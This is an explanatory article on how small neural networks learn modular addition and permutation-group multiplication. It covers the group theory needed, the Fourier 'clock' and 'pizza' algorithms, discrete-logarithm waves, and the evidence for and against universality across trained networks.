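# Do neural networks learn the same algorithm for modular addition and group multiplication?

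## The tasks, the group theory needed, and what universality means

Modular addition is addition on a range of numbers that wraps around at the end, like the hours on a clock. Since 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on this and related tasks, then studied how the trained networks reach their answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's weights into steps a person can follow. A recurring question is whether two networks that solve the same small problem perfectly have learned the same algorithm.

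Comparing outputs can't show whether two networks learned the same algorithm, because any two perfect networks give identical outputs. Comparing individual weights doesn't work either, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Any meaningful similarity must therefore be in the intermediate quantities the networks compute and how they combine them. Describing those quantities requires some group theory.

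### Modular addition as a group

To add two numbers modulo $p$, add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. For example, 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12, and 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. The number 113 comes up often because *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used it for the first network of this kind to be fully reverse-engineered.

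A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must satisfy $(ab)c = a(bc)$, one element (the identity) must leave every element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, with 0 as the identity and $113 - a$ as the inverse of any nonzero $a$. This group is called $C_{113}$, and it is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 produces every element. Modular addition is therefore one case of group composition, the general task of computing the product $ab$ from an ordered pair $(a, b)$.

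*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p - 1$ with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 3 are the powers $2^0, 2^1, 2^2, 2^3$, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents modulo 4. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for a network that receives each number as an unrelated symbol.

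The order of the two inputs does not matter in a cyclic group. The smallest group where it does is $S_3$, the six ways to shuffle three objects. We can name each shuffle by the arrangement it produces from ABC. ABC then leaves everything in place, BAC, CBA and ACB each swap the contents of two places, and BCA and CAB each move everything round by one place. The product $ab$ means "do $b$, then do $a$". Swapping the first two places and then the outer two takes ABC to BAC and then to CAB. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order takes ABC to CBA and then to BCA.

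$S_5$ is the group of permutations of five objects and has 120 elements; $S_6$, the group for six objects, has 720. Every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some permutation group $S_n$ (Cayley's theorem). *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives this as the reason for making $S_5$ its main case.

### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, so combining its elements always gives another element of the subset. In $S_3$, the two shuffles that leave the third place alone form a subgroup, $H = \{\text{ABC}, \text{BAC}\}$. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For a group element $g$, the left coset $gH$ contains every product $gh$ with $h$ in $H$, and the right coset $Hg$ contains every product $hg$.

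A left coset of $H$ contains the shuffles that send C to the same place, because in $gh$ the shuffle from $H$ comes first and leaves C in third place, and $g$ then determines where C goes. For example, $\{\text{CBA}, \text{CAB}\}$ contains the shuffles that put C first. A right coset contains the shuffles that bring the same object to third place, because in $hg$ the shuffle $g$ comes first and $h$ can then rearrange only the first two places. For example, $\{\text{CBA}, \text{BCA}\}$ contains the shuffles that put A third. Both left and right cosets divide the six shuffles into three sets of two.

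Conjugating $H$ by $g$ means forming $gHg^{-1}$, whose elements undo $g$, apply a shuffle from $H$, and then redo $g$. The result is the same kind of subgroup acting on different places. If $g$ swaps the outer places, $H$ becomes $\{\text{ABC}, \text{ACB}\}$, which leaves the *first* place alone. Every left coset of $H$ is also a right coset of a conjugate of $H$. For example, $\{\text{CBA}, \text{CAB}\}$ is a left coset of $H$ and a right coset of $\{\text{ABC}, \text{ACB}\}$, since "C goes to first place" and "first place receives C" describe the same shuffles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole account of networks trained on $S_5$ around this fact.

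The subgroup $\{\text{ABC}, \text{BCA}, \text{CAB}\}$ of $S_3$ has no conjugates other than itself. It consists of the even shuffles, which take an even number of swaps. Its only other coset is the odd shuffles, which are the three single swaps. The parities of $a$ and $b$ determine the parity of $ab$, as with sums of whole numbers. Of the 156 subgroups of $S_5$, the even shuffles are the only one, apart from the whole group and the identity alone, for which the cosets of $a$ and $b$ determine the coset of $ab$.

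### Representations, characters and frequencies

Neural networks multiply vectors by matrices, so it helps to have a way of writing group elements as matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns each element $g$ an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ such that

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

Multiplying matrices then corresponds to composing group elements. For example, $S_3$ can be represented by the six 3 × 3 matrices that permute the coordinates of a vector. All six leave the vector $(1,1,1)$ unchanged, so a single change of coordinates splits each matrix into a 1 × 1 block that always equals 1 and a 2 × 2 block that depends on the permutation. The 2 × 2 block cannot be split further. A representation that cannot be split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep, and every representation of a finite group can be split into irreps.

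The 2 × 2 irrep has a picture. Put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle: the shuffles BCA and CAB become turns by 120 degrees, one each way, and the swaps become reflections. One of the turns and one of the swaps have the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

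The character of an element in a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. $S_3$ has three irreps, with these characters:

| Irrep of $S_3$ | Size of matrix | ABC (identity) | BCA, CAB | BAC, CBA, ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard | 2 × 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The identity always has the largest character, equal to the size of the matrix, and another element can tie with it only if its matrix is also the identity matrix. No other element ties in the standard irrep, but the two turns do in the sign irrep, which depends only on parity. An irrep is called faithful if it gives every element a different matrix, as the standard irrep does and the sign irrep does not. The squares of the sizes of a group's irreps add up to the size of the group, so for $S_3$ we get 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The irreps of $S_5$ have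 sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120.

Cyclic groups have simpler irreps, and these are already familiar from the study of waves. The discrete Fourier transform takes a function $f$ on the numbers 0 to $p-1$ and computes

$$\hat f(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} f(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/p}.$$

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine into one complex number, so $\hat f(k)$ measures how strongly $f$ follows a wave that completes $k$ cycles as $t$ runs through the range. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ describe the same wave. For $p = 113$, that leaves 56 nonzero frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. Together with a constant, these make 113 functions, exactly enough to write any function on the 113 inputs as a weighted sum.

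For each frequency $k$, a number $a$ corresponds to a rotation of the plane by the angle $2\pi k a/p$. Rotating for $a$ and then for $b$ gives the rotation for $a + b$, so the rotations for each frequency form a representation of $C_p$. This representation is irreducible, so each frequency gives an irrep. Its matrix entries are the cosine and sine of frequency $k$ (up to sign), and its character is $2\cos(2\pi k a/p)$.

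For other groups, irreps replace frequencies. Any function on the six shuffles of $S_3$ is a constant, plus a multiple of the sign, plus a mixture of the four entries of the standard matrices. A researcher can therefore treat a neuron's input as a function on the group and measure how much of it belongs to each irrep. But a function that depends only on where C ends up is constant on the left cosets of $H$. Each of those cosets holds one even and one odd shuffle, so the sign part cancels, and everything but the constant lies in the standard irrep. A neuron that tracks cosets will therefore look, in Fourier terms, like one that tracks an irrep.

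### The networks, and grokking

The networks are tiny and share the same basic design. Each input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the slot for that element and 0 everywhere else, so the input doesn't encode that 5 is next to 6. An embedding matrix turns this vector into a shorter list of learned numbers. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of what it receives (its preactivation) and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the neurons' outputs into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

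Chughtai and colleagues gave the two inputs separate embeddings of 256 numbers each and used 128 neurons. In a network like this every neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(L(a) + R(b)\big),$$

where $L$ depends only on the left input and $R$ only on the right. All the real combining of $a$ with $b$ must come from the ReLU. Without it, each logit would be a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, and such a network could not even add: summed over all pairs, the scores of the right answers would equal the scores of the answers that are one too high, which is impossible if the right answer always wins.

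Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 128-number embeddings and 512 neurons. A transformer has an extra step before the neurons, called attention, which mixes the two inputs' vectors in proportions that can depend on the inputs.

The network trains on only some of the possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 pairs and kept the rest for testing. Test accuracy can jump long after a network has fitted its training data, which is called grokking. Power and colleagues, who first reported it, trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 on half of all pairs. It fitted its training data almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but on the other half it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They chose that run to show the effect dramatically,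 and it used no weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero during training). With weight decay, the networks generalised from far less data. The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 took about 10,000 passes through its data to generalise. Nanda and colleagues divided its training into memorisation, the gradual formation of a general mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what was memorised. The visible jump in test accuracy came during cleanup, after the mechanism had formed.

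In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, film reviews and molecules, but more weakly and in a somewhat non-standard set-up. Grokking matters here because it produces networks whose algorithms can be compared. A network that gets thousands of unseen pairs right must have found some structure in the task, whereas one that has only memorised is a lookup table, which leaves little to compare.

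Power and colleagues had already seen signs of that structure. When they projected the output weights into two dimensions, the numbers lay along a circle in some networks trained on modular addition, and the permutations formed clusters in a network trained on $S_5$, with each cluster a coset. They did not work out an algorithm from either plot.

### The universality hypothesis

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks end up alike before they studied these tasks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy. The researchers then matched each neuron with the one in another network whose responses to the same images correlated best with its own. Some neurons had near-perfect matches, but for others the best correlation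 was not much above 0.3, which suggests that one network had learned features the other had not, or at least not in a single neuron.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a hypothesis about mechanisms: analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is a meaningful quantity that the network computes, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. They also objected, reasonably, that correlated responses don't show that two features are the same, since a fur detector and a dog detector will respond to many of the same pictures. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, appeared in several image networks.

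If universality holds, Olah and colleagues suggested, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and use it across networks. If it fails, understanding one network would help little with understanding another, and months of work on a small model may not help at all with the large models people use. In that case, Chughtai and colleagues argued, researchers should work on automated tools that can be run directly on the models of interest.

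They also distinguish a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same specific features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Weak universality is the claim that networks share underlying principles, or a family of circuits, but that which members of the family a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. If two networks both add using waves, but one uses frequencies 14 and 35 and the other uses 8 and 51, that would support the weak version and count against the strong one.

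The meanings of "weak" and "strong" have since shifted a little. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "weak" for networks that converge on the same algorithms and "strong" for networks whose internal representations converge as well, and they judge the strong form to have less support. But two networks could store numbers on the same circles and combine them by different rules, so that their representations agree and their algorithms don't. It is therefore not obvious that the "strong" form implies the "weak" one.

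Group composition is a good setting for testing universality because the inputs and the candidate features can both be listed in full. There are 12,769 pairs to add modulo 113 and 14,400 pairs in $S_5$, few enough to run every one through the network. The candidate features are 56 frequencies for modular addition, and either six nontrivial irreps or 156 subgroups for $S_5$. Nobody has a comparable list for photographs. Researchers can also repeat the comparison on many groups, which gives them a family of related tasks. These advantages did not prevent disagreement, as Stander et al. later disputed Chughtai et al.'s interpretation of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same group.

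Modular addition is an awkward test of the strong claim because the task gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. Multiplying every number by a fixed nonzero $m$, modulo 113, keeps all the sums correct but permutes the frequencies, and because 113 is prime, a suitable $m$ turns any frequency into any other. To a network with one-hot inputs, this only renames the symbols. Which frequencies a network learns must therefore depend on its random starting weights and on which pairs are in the training set, so we should expect different networks to learn different frequencies. $S_5$ is a more demanding test because its irreps differ in size and in which permutations they can tell apart, so a preference shared by all networks would be evidence for the strong claim.

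## Fourier multiplication: how a small transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, gave the first public account of a complete algorithm inside one of these networks. Nanda and colleagues published the full evidence the next year. Their main network was the one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They concluded that it represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer at the resulting angle. They named this algorithm Fourier multiplication. It is also called the "clock", the name Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used in *The Clock and the Pizza* to distinguish it from a rival algorithm.

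### The steps

For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$, so that the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$. The embedding matrix supplies $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and likewise for $b$. This step is easy because the embedding is a lookup table, and training can set each number's entry to any values.

The network then needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which come from the angle-addition identities:

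$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This is the hard step, because it multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Weighted sums can't do that, so the products have to come from attention or from the ReLU neurons. (The two identities are also what comes out of multiplying two rotation matrices, which is how Chughtai and colleagues later extended the idea to other groups.)

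Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$, the output weights can store them, and the network doesn't have to multiply two computed values again. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network repeats these steps at several frequencies and adds the scores.

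For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2 degrees, because dividing 14 × 100 by 113 leaves a remainder of 44. The number 20 sits at 54/113, or 172.0 degrees. The two angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, or 312.2 degrees, which is also the position of 7, since 14 × 7 = 98. The network works with coordinates instead of degrees. It uses the angle-addition identities to combine (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.990, 0.139) into (0.672, −0.741), and the answer 7 scores 1.

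### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. It is 8 more than the correct answer, 7, but 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn, so 15 is next to 7 on this circle. Other frequencies have the same problem because 113 is prime, so each one puts two wrong answers one step away from the right one.

A single frequency is enough to get every answer right, but the margin is small, since the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. The network turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so an answer whose logit is 5 higher than the runner-up's is about 150 times as probable. To get a lead of 5 from frequency 14 alone, the network would have to scale the wave up by a factor of more than 3,000, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

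Adding frequencies is much cheaper, because answers that nearly tie at one frequency usually do badly at another. These are the scores at the five frequencies the main network uses, with equal weights:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
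| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The answer that is off by 8 drops from a near tie to 1.40 out of 5. The strongest wrong answer is now the one off by 16, at 2.59. Scaling each wave by about 2 is enough for a lead of 5. Nanda and colleagues make the same argument using three of the frequencies. They print −0.56 for frequency 52 at 16, where the formula gives −0.65, but this doesn't affect the argument. The real network doesn't weight its frequencies equally, and 42 and 52 have roughly 1.5 times the weight of the other three. Later theoretical work addresses how many frequencies a network needs.

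### The evidence from the main network

The easiest test is to look for the waves in the network's weights and activations. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix and found that only 6 of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength. Five of these mattered later in the network, and the researchers named them the key frequencies. The attention weights and the neurons' outputs also rise and fall regularly as $a$ and $b$ change. This evidence is only suggestive, because it doesn't show how the network combines the two numbers.

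The weights between the neurons and the logits give better evidence. Multiplying the last two weight matrices gives a 113 × 512 table, the neuron-logit map, which holds each neuron's effect on each answer. Its rank, the number of independent patterns across the answers, could be as high as 113 but is about 10, with a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The part of the map outside those ten patterns has less than 0.55 per cent of the whole map's norm, a measure of overall size.

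So the output weights read ten quantities from the neurons, and the algorithm predicts that these should be multiples of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$. The researchers computed all ten for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

which is very nearly the angle-addition identity multiplied by 44. Across the ten quantities, the predicted function alone explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance. The logits fit too. There are over 1.4 million of them, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a formula with five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of their variance.

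Most individual neurons also follow a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. These neurons affect the logits almost entirely through waves of their own frequency. The 44 that follow frequency 14, for example, contribute almost nothing except its cosine and sine. The network therefore runs something like five separate adders in parallel, one for each frequency.

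Attention supplies some of the products. The network reads its answer at an equals sign that comes after $a$ and $b$, and each of its four attention heads puts a mixture of the two inputs' vectors there. The share that a head gives to $a$ is close to

$$\tfrac12 + \gamma\,\big[\cos(w(a+\theta)) - \cos(w(b+\theta))\big],$$

where the frequency and the constants $\gamma$ and $\theta$ depend on the head. This formula explained between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the variance. The head multiplies this share by $a$'s vector, which is itself made of waves, so the result contains products of waves in $a$ and waves in $b$. Two heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both follow frequency 42 with opposite signs, so the products cancel and leave the plain sum of the two embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads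 make up for it by amplifying them. That leaves the ReLU neurons to supply the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

Good fits don't prove that the network relies on the fitted parts, so the researchers also replaced or deleted parts and measured the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, averaged over pairs. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

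| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms of the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

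The last row is the most convincing, because without those ten directions the network does worse than chance. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the middle rows show that the discarded parts weren't helping, but even the 77 per cent drop in the third row is small in absolute terms, because the loss was already almost zero. The second row is only a partial test, because the 79 neurons that didn't fit well kept their original outputs.

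### Other seeds, sizes and moduli

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same set-up but different random seeds. The key frequencies were 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first network; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. The ten-quantity test gave much the same results as before, with the predicted functions explaining 92.7 to 99.3 per cent of the variance. Deleting the key frequencies again raised the loss above chance, and deleting everything else again lowered it.

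No two of the five networks share more than one frequency, so strong universality fails here if "the same features" means the same frequencies.

The researchers then analysed 27 further networks. Six were one-layer transformers trained on between 40 and 90 per cent of the pairs, five had two layers, and ten were trained on the moduli 53 and 109. The last six used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. They concluded that every network that generalises and was trained with weight decay uses some variation of Fourier multiplication.

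This general claim has less support than the findings about the main network. For the 27 networks, they report the key frequencies, how concentrated the spectra are, and the fits for the logits and for the quantities that the output weights use. They don't report analysing individual neurons or attention heads, or deleting key frequencies. In the 21 networks trained with weight decay, cosines at the key frequencies explained between 84 and 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, except for one network where they explained only 63.9 per cent. That network had seen 80 per cent of the pairs and used just two frequencies, 38 and 41, yet it got more than 99.95 per cent of the test pairs right. For the dropout networks, the figure ranged from 71 to 89 per cent, and their embeddings weren't sparse at all.

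The waves don't depend on grokking. In this wider set, networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised straight away and still showed a handful of key frequencies.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of structure in a recurrent network, which, unlike a transformer, reads its inputs one at a time. Fitting the predicted waves to the network's last layer left relative errors of 0.7 per cent at frequency 47 and 0.5 per cent at frequency 29.

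### What the logits leave open

That fit shows that the cosine and sine of the combined angle are present at the end. Any method that finds the combined angle would pass the same test, whether or not it multiplied sines and cosines, so the recurrent-network paper goes too far in treating the fit as the conclusive step in showing that the network uses Fourier multiplication.

The logits have the same limitation, because many different computations can produce the same logits. In the extreme case, a network could look up $a+b$ in a memorised table and output the matching cosines, and its logits would fit the formula perfectly. Success on unseen pairs rules out the table, but not other ways of computing the angle.

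Zhong and colleagues found a real example. In some of their networks, each frequency contributes

$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logits. The extra factor doesn't involve $c$, so for any given pair of inputs it scales all the answers together and leaves their order unchanged. They cut one such network down to a single circle and compared the two formulas. The version with the extra factor explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits. The plain cosine of Fourier multiplication, which was the wrong formula for this network, still explained about 75 per cent.

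If the extra factor is exactly as written, the wrong formula, a plain cosine with the best-fitting weight, will still explain $8/\pi^2$ of the variance, or about 81 per cent. A fit in the eighties is therefore weak evidence for Fourier multiplication. The main network's 95 per cent is well above that range, as are the fits for the ten quantities read from its neurons, but some of the two-layer networks fall within it, at 84 to 88 per cent. The low fit of the network at 63.9 per cent needs a different explanation. The quantities that its output weights read at frequencies 38 and 41 fit well (94 per cent on average), so most of the missing variance probably lies outside those two frequencies.

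Even for the main network, researchers only partly know how the multiplication happens. Attention multiplies at only two of the five frequencies, though Zhong and colleagues describe its ability to multiply as crucial to this algorithm. For the other three, Nanda and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs contain the right products, but they don't derive from the weights how a ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero, produces them.

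### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition with the numbers relabelled, so a network that adds on circles should multiply on circles too. The first study of the inside of such networks seemed to contradict this. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97, with three seeds for each. The networks trained on addition used a few frequencies, as usual, but those trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with a bias towards cosines. The researchers didn't try to work out the full algorithm.

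A small case shows what could be going on. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| cos(60° × exponent) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm to base 3. Multiplying 4 by 5 adds their exponents to give 3 modulo 6, which is the exponent of 6. A network could do this addition on a circle with six positions, and the bottom row is one of the waves it would need. The wave is smooth in the order of the table, but its values in ordinary number order are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.

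An ordinary Fourier transform of such a wave doesn't merely look messy. It comes out perfectly flat. Write $\chi(t) = e^{2\pi i m \log(t)/(p-1)}$ for the wave that has frequency $m$ in the exponents. Adding exponents multiplies numbers, so $\chi(st) = \chi(s)\chi(t)$. For any nonzero frequency $k$, substituting $t/k$ for $t$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{p-1} \chi(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/p} \;=\; \overline{\chi(k)}\,\sum_{t=1}^{p-1} \chi(t)\,e^{-2\pi i t/p}.$$

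The factor in front has size 1, so the strength doesn't depend on $k$. A network that stored one clean wave in the exponents, with its cosine and sine equally strong, would show every ordinary frequency at the same strength. Furuta and colleagues saw something close to this.

Furuta and colleagues took the attention and neuron weights from a network trained on addition, froze them, and trained only a new embedding and unembedding for multiplication. The network learned to multiply, and weights from multiplication also sped up training on addition. Reusing the embeddings instead made things worse. One would expect these results if the two tasks differ only in their labels, and they suggested that the algorithm might be transferable. But the test is erratic, since weights from a network trained on subtraction failed to transfer even to subtraction.

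Two other groups used the discrete logarithm explicitly. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, set the weights by hand for a network that multiplies using waves in the exponents, with squaring in place of ReLU. They then trained a network of this kind modulo 97 and found that its neurons' weights became largely periodic once they reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, got a similar result without a neural network. They used kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, and repeatedly re-weighted the inputs by how strongly they affected the output. Modulo 61, the learned weightings for addition had clear stripes. The weightings for multiplication looked unstructured until the researchers reordered them by discrete logarithm, after which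 they also showed stripes.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper, Nguyen (2026) applied the transformer set-up of Nanda and colleagues to multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, which has no discrete logarithm. With the numbers in ordinary order, the embedding's spectrum was almost flat, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 (0 means evenly spread, and values near 1 mean concentrated at very few frequencies). When the numbers were reordered by powers of 3, the coefficient rose to 0.58 and four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56). In this new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order.

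Nguyen presents this as overturning the work of Furuta and colleagues and of Doshi and colleagues, claiming that both analysed multiplication with the ordinary Fourier transform. Furuta and colleagues did, but Doshi and colleagues reordered by discrete logarithm before measuring anything. The confusion may come from their hand-built network, which spreads its neurons over many frequencies. Nguyen's new finding is that a trained ReLU transformer needs only a few frequencies.

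The evidence is still much weaker than for addition. Nguyen reports no fit to the logits and deletes no frequencies, so the case for the trigonometric steps depends on striped neuron activations and the analogy with addition. The paper gives full results for only one network. Its conclusion mentions ten primes between 59 and 113, all with sparse spectra and 4 to 7 key frequencies, and states that about 80 per cent of seeds at 113 learned the mechanism. It doesn't include tables for either claim, the number of seeds, or a description of what the other fifth learned. Nguyen nevertheless calls the mechanism universal, which is too strong given that a fifth of the networks apparently did something else.

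Those missing details would be useful because multiplication modulo 113 is in one respect a better test of strong universality than addition. The exponents run modulo 112, which isn't prime, so the frequencies aren't interchangeable as they are in addition. The exponents of a number and its negative differ by 56, so every even frequency puts the two numbers at the same point on the circle. Of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network, only 47 is odd and therefore separates them. If networks trained from other seeds also combined one odd frequency with several even ones, that would be a kind of shared pattern that addition modulo 113 can't reveal.

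## Clock and pizza: two ways to add on a circle

The factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in some networks' logits comes from a different way of adding on a circle. Zhong and colleagues discovered this method after removing the part of the transformer that seemed best suited to multiplying. In their Model A, attention is constant and always weights $a$ and $b$ equally, so it can only add their vectors. Model B has ordinary attention, like the main network of Nanda and colleagues. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the rest of the paper uses them as here.) Both models are one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 neurons, and both learned addition modulo 59 from 80 per cent of the pairs.

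Model A still got every pair right. Its embeddings put the numbers on circles, as Model B's do, but it had to compute the sum of two points on a circle without any products from attention. It learned to do this with the pizza algorithm.

### Averaging two points

Take two points on a circle of radius 1, at the angles $wa$ and $wb$. Their midpoint lies on the line that bisects the angle between them, and its distance from the centre is the cosine of half that angle. In coordinates:

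$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The difference $a-b$ sets how far the average is from the centre, and the sum $a+b$ sets the line through the centre on which it lies. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their averages on one line. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle of that line. Doubling gives the same result whichever side of the centre the average is on, because the two sides are half a turn apart, which doubles to a full turn.

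An ordinary clock face shows this well, with $p = 12$ and each number at 30 degrees times its value:

| Pair | Right answer | Distance of the average from the centre | Angle of the average | Angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 210° | 60° |
| 3 + 11 | 2 | 0.50 | 30° | 60° |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 0 | none | none |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 0 | none | none |

The answer 2 is at 60 degrees, so the method works for both 8 + 6 and 3 + 11, whose averages are at opposite ends of the same line. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name.

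The method fails for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The numbers in each pair are at opposite points of the circle, so both averages are exactly at the centre, and the average can't be used to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The same happens for every pair of numbers that differ by 6.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs are nearly opposite. The average of the worst pairs is only 0.027 from the centre. On a circle of 59, the second-best answer already scores 0.994 times as much as the right answer. The short distance from the centre shrinks that small lead further, so a little noise is enough to cause a mistake.

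### How the neurons double the angle

The neurons can double an angle because ReLU contains an absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{|x|}{2}$$

The pizza algorithm needs a function that gives the same value at both ends of a line, and an absolute value does this. Zhong and colleagues give a small version of the circuit. If the average has coordinates $(x, y)$, then $|x| - |y|$ is roughly the average's length times the cosine of twice its angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. Each absolute value takes two neurons, one for $x$ and one for $-x$, so the whole circuit has eight.

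For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the average is (−0.75, −0.433), and the eight neurons turn it into (0.317, 0.612), which points at 62.6 degrees. The answer 2 is at 60 degrees and its neighbours are at 30 and 90, so the circuit picks 2 by a wide margin. On a circle of 59, however, the answers are only 6.1 degrees apart, and this circuit can be off by slightly more than half of that, so it would sometimes pick a neighbour.

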